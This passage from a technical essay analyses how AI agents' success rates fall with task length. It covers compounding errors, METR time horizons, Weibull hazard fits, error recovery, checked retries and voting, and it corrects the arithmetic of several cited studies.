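A further test shows that the hazard rate can be far lower than the overall error rate. Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the count now went wrong in all 20 runs. The hazard rate for the count was only 0.7% per step, but 63% of all lines had a wrong count because after one slip the model kept adding one to the wrong number. When Serval raised a correct count by ten, the model continued from the false number in every run. If a reminder of the true count preceded each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

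### Geometric decay in nine older models

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), by a Microsoft AI engineer working as an independent researcher, is the most direct test of the formula's shape. It covers 10,664 runs by nine models, all well behind current systems. They range from a Llama model with about a billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3, and include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The four tasks are synthetic. In three, the model tracks account balances, follows a variable through repeated reassignments, or applies edits to a short string. In the fourth, it uses a tool to follow a hidden chain of links, and discovers each link only when it inspects the one before.

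Mittal varied the number of steps, up to 32, and fitted three curves to the results for each of the 36 combinations of model and task. A geometric curve, the shape pⁿ produces, fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some number of steps and then dropped sharply.

This shows that compounding fits the data better than a straight line or a sudden drop, but not that p is constant. The comparison included no curve in which the hazard rate gradually rises or falls, and no combination had more than five lengths to fit. On the tool-use task, for example, one 72-billion-parameter model succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps and 13% at sixteen, where a constant p would predict 76%.

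Mittal argues that the hazard rate rises, because average step accuracy in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. But Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered from an error and that accuracy did not return afterwards, which suggests that the study scored each step against the true state. Accuracy scored that way must fall even if the hazard rate stays constant. An agent with a constant p of 95% and no ability to recover would average 86% over the first five steps of a fifteen-step run and 51% over the last five (author's arithmetic). Mittal would have had to look only at runs that were still free of errors to detect a rising hazard rate.

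A clearer problem is that the study's projections don't follow from its stated reliability. Mittal applies the geometric law to a mean reliability of 0.61 per step, and reports expected success of 0.42 on eight-step tasks and 0.24 on hundred-step tasks. But 0.61 to the power 8 is about 0.02, and 0.61 to the power 100 is effectively zero. No single value of p gives both reported figures, since 0.42 over eight steps requires a p of about 0.90 and 0.24 over a hundred steps requires about 0.986. Perhaps Mittal raised each combination's reliability to the power of the number of steps before averaging. If so, the 0.24 would come mostly from combinations with almost no errors, and would be a poor estimate for a typical agent.

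Mittal calls eventual collapse a mathematical certainty because no model reached a p of exactly one. This is true if p stays fixed below one and errors are not repaired, but the collapse may come only in runs longer than anyone needs. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent tool calls, and presents the result as a reply to pessimism about pⁿ. The result is still consistent with the formula, since an agent with a p of about 99.65% would finish 196 steps half the time (author's arithmetic), and the experiment made the model's arithmetic more reliable by having it repeat calculations and compare the answers.

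Current models still succeed less often on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D worlds in which events unfold in stages. GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold, scored about a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI. We cannot tell from such scores whether the hazard rate changed during a run, because success falls with length either way.

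If long or error-filled text were the main problem, cutting it should help, but experiments have had conflicting results. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3-12B lasted longer on running sums when it could see only the most recent turns. Mittal found that success fell faster with task length when models received a summary of the current state and a shortened history. The results may differ because of what was cut. A running sum requires only the latest total, whereas Mittal suggests that the models had been relying on their own earlier reasoning. *LEAD* (2026) compares shortening the text with splitting a task into isolated steps, and attributes most of the gain in reliability to the isolation.

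### What correlation does to success

Errors in real agent runs are not independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found them linked in runs of up to 50 steps by four models. Whether such links help or hurt can be calculated, but published claims about it conflict.

Suppose a task has two steps and the agent gets each one right in 90% of all runs. The table shows the share of runs with each outcome (author's arithmetic).

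| Relation between the errors | Both steps right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors never coincide | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Errors always coincide | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

The agent averages 0.2 errors per run in every row, but positive correlation concentrates the errors in fewer runs, so more runs have none, as with the two components that break together. For any two steps, the chance of getting both right is the product of the two accuracies plus the covariance, which measures how strongly success on one step goes with success on the other.

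Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim the opposite in *Beyond pass@1*. They argue that a confused agent tends to stay confused, so errors are positively correlated, and that this makes success fall faster than geometrically. They correctly derive that correlation increases the variance in the number of errors per run, but then treat the extra variance as lowering the chance of a run with no errors. For two steps that each succeed with probability 0.9 and whose errors always coincide, their formula gives a success probability of at most 0.75, but the true value is 0.90. When any error is fatal, staying confused after the first mistake does no further harm because the run has already failed, which is also why self-conditioning is harmless in that case.

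Their data come from 23,392 runs by ten open models on tasks in software, web research and document processing. They assume that "long" tasks have about four times as many steps as "short" ones, so under a geometric decline the long-task success rate would be the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B should then succeed on 33% of long tasks, but it succeeded on 22%, which they cite as evidence for their claim. But eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than this rule predicts (author's arithmetic). Mistral Small reached 63% against a prediction of 30%. On medium tasks, with twice as many steps as short ones, six of the ten fell below the prediction, one of them by a fraction of a point.

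The data therefore do not show that success generally falls faster than geometrically. The step counts are also too rough for a firm test, because the researchers grouped tasks by how long they take people. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. Where success did fall faster, harder steps are a better explanation than correlation. The share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest, which suggests that the longest tasks were harder from the start.

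In *Grounded Scaling*, a position paper, Ding and Wang (2026) correctly say that positive correlation between steps can raise the chance of completing a chain and that negative correlation lowers it. The paper is about unreliable websites and services, but the same mathematics applies to unreliable models. Ding and Wang suppose that all the steps in a session share a hidden condition, such as whether a supplier's stock data are up to date. If a good session makes every step more likely to succeed, the chance of completing the whole chain can exceed the product of the average step accuracies.

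They also claim that success must still shrink exponentially with length unless some sessions are entirely free of failures, but this is too strong. Suppose reliability is the same for every step within a session but varies evenly between 0 and 1 across sessions. No session is then perfect, yet the chance of completing n steps is 1/(n + 1) (author's arithmetic), which approaches zero much more slowly than any exponential. The chance is 9% for ten steps, where raising the average reliability of 0.5 to the tenth power would give 0.1%, and 1% for a hundred steps.

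A shared condition can also make the hazard rate fall during a run. For example, an agent might understand the user's request in half of its runs and then get each step right 99% of the time, but misread the request in the other half and get each step right only 50% of the time. Over all runs, it gets the first step right 74.5% of the time. Multiplying that figure over ten steps predicts a 5% success rate, but the true rate is 45%. The hazard rate falls from 25.5% at the first step to about 1% at the tenth (author's arithmetic), even though the agent has not become any better at the work. It falls because almost all the runs in which the agent misread the request have already failed.

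## How success falls with task length on METR's tasks

Researchers can't count the steps in most software work as they can in ledgers and running sums. The largest body of evidence on software tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a person takes to complete it. If each minute of that time carries the same risk of a fatal error, the compounding model predicts how success falls as tasks get longer.

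### From human working time to a time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, 2026). To measure the length of most tasks, METR pays experienced professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent usually attempts each task six or eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

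METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. In a post from March 2026 on its modelling choices, METR gives a formula that is equivalent to

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by 2 to the power β. The 80% horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds four times in five, is h multiplied by one quarter to the power 1/β.

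A time horizon measures a task by how long it takes people, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Having to get all thousand right would be the purest case of compounding failure risk, but METR's long tasks are more like debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

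Horizons have grown quickly, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 in the January table, and to just under 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in the March post. The longest horizons are the least certain. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

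METR published another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. They also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

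### A constant risk per minute

Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, as the number of surviving atoms does over time in radioactive decay, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. This is the compounding model with each minute of human work as a step.

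Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one. The 80% horizon should therefore be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

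The model also explains why METR found almost the same doubling time, about seven months, for 50% and 80% horizons. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, the horizon at every success rate doubles every seven months. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's data for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic ones, with one free parameter instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. But he did not test the fit formally, and said that a formal test was needed.

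People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than the exponential model predicts. On METR's graph it was about 50% for tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% for tasks of twelve hours. Ord writes that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at twelve hours, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, whereas his own rule is to square it. The correct prediction is 0.4% (author's arithmetic), so people departed from the model much further than Ord's essay suggests.

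### A risk that falls with length

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis of METR's data that Gus Hamilton had carried out in January. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

success = exp(−(λt)^k).

When k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. The hazard rises with length when k is above 1, as in a part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6, and found a value of about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the hazard falls to 40% of its value when length increases tenfold.

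The table shows what these values mean for agents, or people, with the same 50% horizon (author's arithmetic).

| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Double | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k therefore means higher success on long tasks and lower success on short ones. It also fits the human results that a constant hazard did not fit. A k of 0.37 predicts 22% success at twelve hours, compared with the observed figure of just over 20%.

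Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also noted that k had barely changed as models improved over the years. The improvement had come from changes in λ, which lower the hazard at all lengths by the same proportion.

METR's published 50% and 80% horizons allow a rough check. If a Weibull curve passes through both points, its shape parameter k equals ln 0.32 divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. Both horizons for GPT-5 come from the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 follows from percentages in METR's March post.

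| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied k (author's arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (old suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 70 min | 0.49 |

In the column, newer models seem to be moving towards the human value, but this is probably misleading. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k because its 50% horizon was outstanding but its 80% horizon was ordinary. However, Hamilton's fit to the underlying results gave it a k similar to other models', which puzzled Ord.

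One possible answer, from METR's March post, is that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve from which METR reads both the 50% and 80% horizons. When METR treated Opus 4.6 as having passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had only improved, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. This raises the implied k from 0.49 to roughly 0.75 (author's arithmetic). Until March 2026, METR's fitting method also included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which lowered the implied k for the first three models in the table.

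Errors in the task lengths flatten the curve further, because some tasks that look long are really short. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. METR tried to correct for these errors by adding more noise, measuring how the results changed and extrapolating back to no noise. For a Weibull fit to Opus 4.6, the correction raises k from about 0.50 to 0.66 (author's arithmetic from METR's adjusted horizons). METR regards these corrections as very uncertain, but they suggest that a good part of the gap between k and 1 comes from imprecise measurement.

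### Reliability at 99%

Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fitted about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead. METR later tested how well several curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, while the Weibull and the usual logistic did about as well as each other. Differences in slope between individual models are therefore mostly too noisy to use.

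The curves differ most far from the middle of the data. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain. For an agent with a 12-hour half-life, a constant hazard would give a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, whereas a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 would give 37 seconds (author's arithmetic). With a ten-minute horizon the agent could do small jobs unattended, but with a 37-second horizon it would need supervision for almost everything.

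More runs on the same tasks would not be enough to measure a 99% horizon. One of the main researchers behind the measure, writing for METR nine months after it was first published, estimated that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, because if broken tasks limited every model to 98% success, every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR has about 230 tasks for the whole range from one second to more than 20 hours.

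### Easy and hard tasks in one average

METR's data show whether an agent passed, but not when in a run it failed. The falling hazard comes from comparing success on short tasks with success on longer tasks that are not extensions of the short ones, so it does not directly show what happens "as a task goes on", the phrase in the title of Ord's post.

Suppose that an agent is 99% reliable per step on half of a benchmark's tasks and 90% reliable on the other half, and that any error makes the run fail. At 50 steps it completes 61% of the easier tasks and 0.5% of the harder ones, or 31% overall. An agent with the average reliability, 94.5%, on every task would complete only 6%. Across the whole benchmark, the hazard (the chance that a surviving run fails at the next step) falls from 5.5% at the first step to 1.1% at the fiftieth, even though it is constant on each task, because almost all the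 runs that survive that long are on the easier tasks (author's arithmetic).

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first essay and applied the same reasoning to people. METR's human results combine the work of people with different abilities, so a low k for humans doesn't necessarily mean that any one person becomes less likely to fail as the work proceeds.

Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time (author's arithmetic).

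Differences in hazard rate between tasks could account for the whole curve. If hazard rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks, average success at length t is 1/(1 + mt), where m is the mean hazard rate. This is exactly METR's logistic formula with β = 1, and it makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 15 and 59 minutes are almost exactly in that ratio. They fit this very wide spread of constant hazards even better than they fit a single constant hazard, which is roughly how Ord read them. Any Weibull curve with k below 1 is also the average of some set of constant-hazard curves, so its shape alone cannot rule out a constant hazard on every task.

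Variation between tasks could explain the falling hazard, but so could agents noticing and repairing their errors, or a fixed risk of misreading the instructions at the start. Differences in task difficulty might even hide a hazard that rises within each run, which would be consistent with the falling step accuracy in some controlled experiments. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know when each failed run became unrecoverable.

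Cozmin Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute looked for further evidence in the differences between METR's fitted curve and the actual results. Some groups of models did better or worse than the curve predicted on the same tasks, and some groups of tasks were easier or harder than predicted for the same models. Ududec's *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025) starts from the chain rule, which gives the probability of a sequence of steps as the product of the steps' conditional probabilities. This product equals exp(−S), where S is the sum of the steps' surprisals, the negative logarithms of those probabilities.

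Ududec assumes that S grows as a power of task length, with adjustments for the model and the task. Without those adjustments, this is Hamilton's Weibull curve, and the power corresponds to k. When Ududec fitted the model to METR's data, the pattern among models disappeared but the pattern among tasks remained. He doesn't know why. Groups of tasks may share some difficulty that length doesn't capture, but the residuals alone aren't enough to identify it.

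Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for AI over part of its range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve relating the two, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Where the curve is flat, the hazard per minute appears to fall as tasks get longer, regardless of how the failure rate changes during a run.

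### How long the threshold takes to cross

Under a constant hazard, success on a fixed task rises from 10% to 90% as the horizon doubles about 4.5 times. For a Weibull curve, the number of doublings is about 4.5 divided by k, provided that k stays the same as models improve. The table also includes METR's logistic fit for Opus 4.6, which has a β of about 0.59. The author did all the arithmetic.

| Curve | Doublings from 10% to 90% | At four months each | At seven months each |
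|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4.5 | 18 months | 31 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 7.4 | 30 months | 52 months |
| Logistic, β = 0.59 | 10.7 | 43 months | 75 months |

METR's January analysis gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Even at the fastest of these rates, the climb would take about 13 months under a constant hazard. The growth rate is better established than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

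If the falling hazard comes entirely from differences between tasks, the success rate on each task still climbs over 4.5 doublings. The longer figure for k = 0.6 describes the average success rate across tasks of the same length, and agents start succeeding at some of these much earlier than at others. A user with one job could then see an agent go from usually failing to usually succeeding in a year and a half, while the average for jobs of that length took two and a half years to make the same change.

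Outside METR's suite, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its own research work. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The longer tasks take twice as long, so a constant hazard would predict success rates on them of 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates imply a k of about 0.47 in March and 0.44 in October. If the hazard kept falling at the same rate, the success rate on either group of tasks would take nearly three years to rise from 10% to 90% (author's arithmetic). This trend is based on only two dates, and the mix of tasks may have changed between them.

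The position of the threshold varies more than its width. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of METR's chart and similar forecasts, puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks in late 2026 at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. By the critique's calculation, extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR itself has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work, which METR's researcher attributes partly to poor perception. Even a 40-fold gap is more than five doublings, or about 21 months of progress at four months per doubling. An agent can therefore usually succeed at tasks of a given length in one kind of work and almost never succeed at tasks of the same length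 in another.

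## What error recovery does to the exponent

The compounding model leaves out repair, although agents can often rerun a failed command or restore an earlier version of a file. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, which is 1 − p, and let d be the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs before they ruin the task. The rate of unrepaired errors is then e(1 − d), and the chance of completing n steps is

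(1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ, or approximately exp(−n × e × (1 − d)).

An agent that makes an error on 5% of steps and repairs none of them completes 0.6% of hundred-step tasks. If it repairs 90% of its errors, it completes 61% of those tasks. The author calculated these figures and, unless a source is named, the others in this section.

### How repair moves the threshold

Repairing a share d of errors multiplies the horizon length by 1/(1 − d). If an agent repairs half of its errors, its horizon doubles. If it repairs 90%, its horizon grows tenfold, as it would if the per-step error rate fell tenfold. Raising the success rate on a long task from 10% to 90% still takes a 22-fold cut in e, but the rise starts at a higher error rate. A constant d also lowers the hazard rate by the same proportion at every task length, so it cannot explain why success on METR's tasks falls more slowly with length for people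 than for models (a Weibull k of about 0.37 for people and about 0.6 for models).

The threshold becomes steeper if better models also repair a larger share of their errors. If the per-step error rate e and the unrepaired share 1 − d each fall as training compute to the power −0.25, their product falls as compute to the power −0.5. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% then takes about 480 times as much compute, compared with about 230,000 times if the repaired share stays constant. If better models repair a smaller share, perhaps because only their hardest errors remain, the threshold becomes more gradual.

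Repairs also take steps, and the agent can make new errors during them. If each repair takes ten steps, the agent in the opening example needs about 182 steps on average to do a hundred steps' worth of work, and its success rate falls from 61% to about 40%. If each repair took 23 steps, the agent would create repair work faster than it could finish it.

Miranda proposes testing a model in which an agent is either on track or off track, with some chance at each step of moving between the two. If every error can be repaired and only the final state counts, the success rate levels off as tasks get longer. With a 5% chance per step of leaving the track and a 50% chance of returning, the agent is on track 91% of the time after ten steps or ten thousand. In this model, success decays exponentially only if some errors are permanent. Miranda offers the model as a hypothesis and reports no results.

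### Reversible and irreversible errors

An agent cannot undo some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The share of such errors puts a ceiling on d. If one error in fifty is irreversible, an agent that makes an error on 5% of steps can complete at most 90% of hundred-step tasks and 37% of thousand-step tasks, however good it is at noticing mistakes.

The environment also affects whether the agent finds out that a repair is needed. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compares coding agents with robots. A computer reports whether a command succeeded, tests show whether code works, and error messages help locate the fault. When a robot closes its gripper, nothing reports whether it has picked up the cup. Programmers built the software signals over decades, long before coding agents existed. The same model can therefore have a high d in a well-tested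 code repository and a low d in a kitchen, which gives it a different competence floor in each.

Even on a computer, signs of an error may appear late. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 619 failed runs by six agents on long desktop tasks, in which an early mistake may end up in a file or database that later steps rely on. The error became visible a median of 17 steps after the agent made it. In one run, Kimi-K3 failed to open a customer's order history at step 3, but the mistake became visible only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished.

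### Measured rates of recovery

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from errors without outside help. The study covered 1,259 runs on computer and web tasks. Two language models proposed error labels, and three researchers checked them. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%, often within a few steps. If the unrepaired errors were all fatal, this recovery rate would make an agent's horizon about 2.1 times as long, roughly the growth expected in four months on METR's trend.

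The rate was 55% on the computer tasks and 33% on the web tasks. The difference can't be attributed to the type of task alone, because different models did the two sets of tasks and the web records had no screenshots for the researchers to check for repairs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 did the computer tasks. One model averaged 1.9 errors per run and repaired 46% of them, while the other two averaged 1.0 and 0.8 errors and repaired 66% and 61%. That left about 1.05, 0.35 and 0.31 unrepaired errors per run. The relative gap between the weakest model and the other two is wider after repair than before, which fits the idea that e and 1 − d improve together. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the model with the fewest errors did not repair the largest share.

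*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that stronger models always recover better. It divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. If each stage works 80% of the time, the agent repairs 51% of its errors. Without outside feedback, the weaker models in the study corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as the stronger one. The paper proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to fix. The weaker models include GPT-3.5, so the result may not apply to current agents.

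Hu and colleagues found much lower recovery than Duan and colleagues. They restarted failed runs up to 25 steps after the decisive error and let an agent continue. The agent saw the earlier steps as its own history and was not warned of the error. Across six agents and six starting points, the agents noticed the error at most 44% of the time and completed at most 25.5% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Kimi-K3 completed 67% of the tasks in a related benchmark from a clean start, but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

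The two studies sampled different errors. Duan and colleagues counted all errors, including those that agents fixed almost at once. Hu and colleagues used only errors that agents failed to undo and that led to failure, which left out the easy cases. Agents seem to repair about half of their errors, mostly soon after making them, and to have much more trouble with the rest, a difference that a single value of d doesn't capture.

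Some recovery benchmarks do not measure d. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that several check only whether independent runs agree on the best action after a failure. If every available action fails, the actions all tie at zero and the runs agree almost perfectly. Two actions that succeed 90% and 80% of the time also produce the same pattern of agreement as two that succeed 20% and 10% of the time.

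### The reply to LeCun

LeCun's argument against language models also assumes that errors are permanent. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates the point that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself, so the error may spread through the rest of its reasoning. A model cannot delete text it has already generated, but it can correct itself in later text, and an agent can often reverse an action.

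A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* suggests that models will be bad at recovering from their own errors because they learn from human text, which rarely contains the kinds of mistakes that models make. For example, if a model commenting on a chess game wrongly writes that the queen was captured, it continues as if this were true and moves further from anything it saw in training. To learn to recover, it would need a huge collection of model mistakes with corrections, which the commenter thought would probably never exist.

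Hu and colleagues built a small collection of this kind, with 8,577 recorded runs in which an agent makes an error of its own and the run later recovers. After training on them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B noticed 35% of errors on new tasks, up from 20%, but still missed nearly two-thirds. Its best-of-three success rate from a clean start on the related benchmark rose from 9% to 24.5%. Training can therefore help without examples of every possible mistake.

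LeCun's formula also gives every token the same chance of ruining the answer. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the uniform error rate as well. They divide tokens into a few key ones, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a large majority that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. If an answer of n tokens has K key tokens, the chance that it is correct is about

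(1 − e_key)^K × (1 − e_non)^(n − K),

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for the two kinds of token. Arbuzov and colleagues expect e_non to approach zero as the context grows, so that reliability depends almost entirely on K.

About 9% of tokens in natural text reportedly depend strongly on distant context. If only those tokens carry a 1% risk of error, a thousand-token answer is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carries that risk. But if the share stays at 9%, the number of these tokens, K, grows in proportion to the answer's length, n. The chance of a correct answer therefore still falls exponentially with length, to about 0.01% at ten thousand tokens.

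Arbuzov and colleagues assume that K grows more slowly than n, or stops growing, and from this they conclude that the decline is slower than exponential. They acknowledge that nobody has measured K and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The assumption may hold for a long essay that defends a single claim, but it is less plausible for agents, because a longer task usually requires more decisions.

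### Retrying with an imperfect checker

An agent can also check each step and repeat it if the check fails. Wang and colleagues calculate the effect for a checker that gives the right verdict with probability α, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the checker orders another attempt is

r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α.

The first term covers good attempts that the checker wrongly rejects, and the second covers bad attempts that it correctly rejects. With up to m attempts, the step ends in an accepted success with probability

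pα × (1 − rᵐ) / (1 − r).

A perfect checker reduces a step's chance of failure to (1 − p)ᵐ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and m is the number of attempts. A checker that is right half the time makes the step less reliable than a single unchecked attempt.

A false alarm from a checker usually leads only to another attempt, while a false pass lets the error through to the next step before it can be fixed. Wang and colleagues tested their robot's checker on 90 moments from recorded runs and found it 93.3% accurate. All its errors were false passes, including two of the 30 failed attempts. They calculate that checking raises success from 33% to 91% on a five-step task with 80% reliability per attempt and up to five attempts at each step.

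With the same checker, reliability per step would not rise above about 98% even with unlimited attempts, so the robot would finish only about 15% of hundred-step tasks. The formula also assumes that each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. Wang and colleagues consider this conservative, because a well-designed system adjusts its next attempt after a failure. The assumption is optimistic if the agent repeats the same misunderstanding, or if failed attempts in the context mislead it, as Cheng and colleagues found.

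Checking whole runs can be even harder than checking individual steps. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten agents in which generating several complete runs did not reliably improve results, partly because the agents could not tell which run had solved the task.

Ding and Wang argue that retries do not remove exponential decay, and that limiting the total number of attempts makes it worse because a longer task leaves fewer attempts for each step. This is true if the agent divides its attempts equally in advance. If it draws them from a common pool as needed, there is a sharp threshold. Suppose an agent with a perfect checker has 125 attempts for a hundred-step task. At 75% reliability per attempt, it finishes about 12% of the time, because it usually runs out of attempts. At 85%, it finishes about 95% of the time.

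### Voting and a truly sharp threshold

Voting allows repetition without a checker. The system generates answers to a single step until one of them leads by k votes, and then accepts that answer. If there are only two possible answers and each vote is right with probability p, the step is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Here k is the required lead, not the Weibull k. Voting raises the odds of a right answer to the power k. With a lead of 10, voting raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 98%, but lowers it from 40% to 2%. As k grows, the curve approaches a vertical jump at p = 0.5.

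Making a task longer, by contrast, mainly moves the threshold. The table compares the per-attempt error rates at which a system completes 10% and 90% of hundred-step tasks (author's arithmetic).

| How the system handles errors | Error rate at 10% success | Error rate at 90% success | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 2.3% | 0.11% | 22-fold |
| Repairs 90% of errors | 23% | 1.1% | 22-fold |
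| Up to three attempts, perfect checker | 28% | 10% | 2.8-fold |
| Voting, lead of 3 | 22% | 9% | 2.4-fold |
| Voting, lead of 10 | 41% | 34% | 1.2-fold |

Repairing a fixed share of errors multiplies the error rate by a constant, which moves the threshold. Voting and perfectly checked retries take the error rate, or the odds of an error, to a power, which makes the threshold sharper. When many attempts are allowed, retries with a checker that misses a fixed share of failures move the threshold too, because the errors that get through are roughly proportional to the original error rate e.

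*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before it answers, and gave each move to a separate call. The prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system accepted the first answer to lead by three votes.

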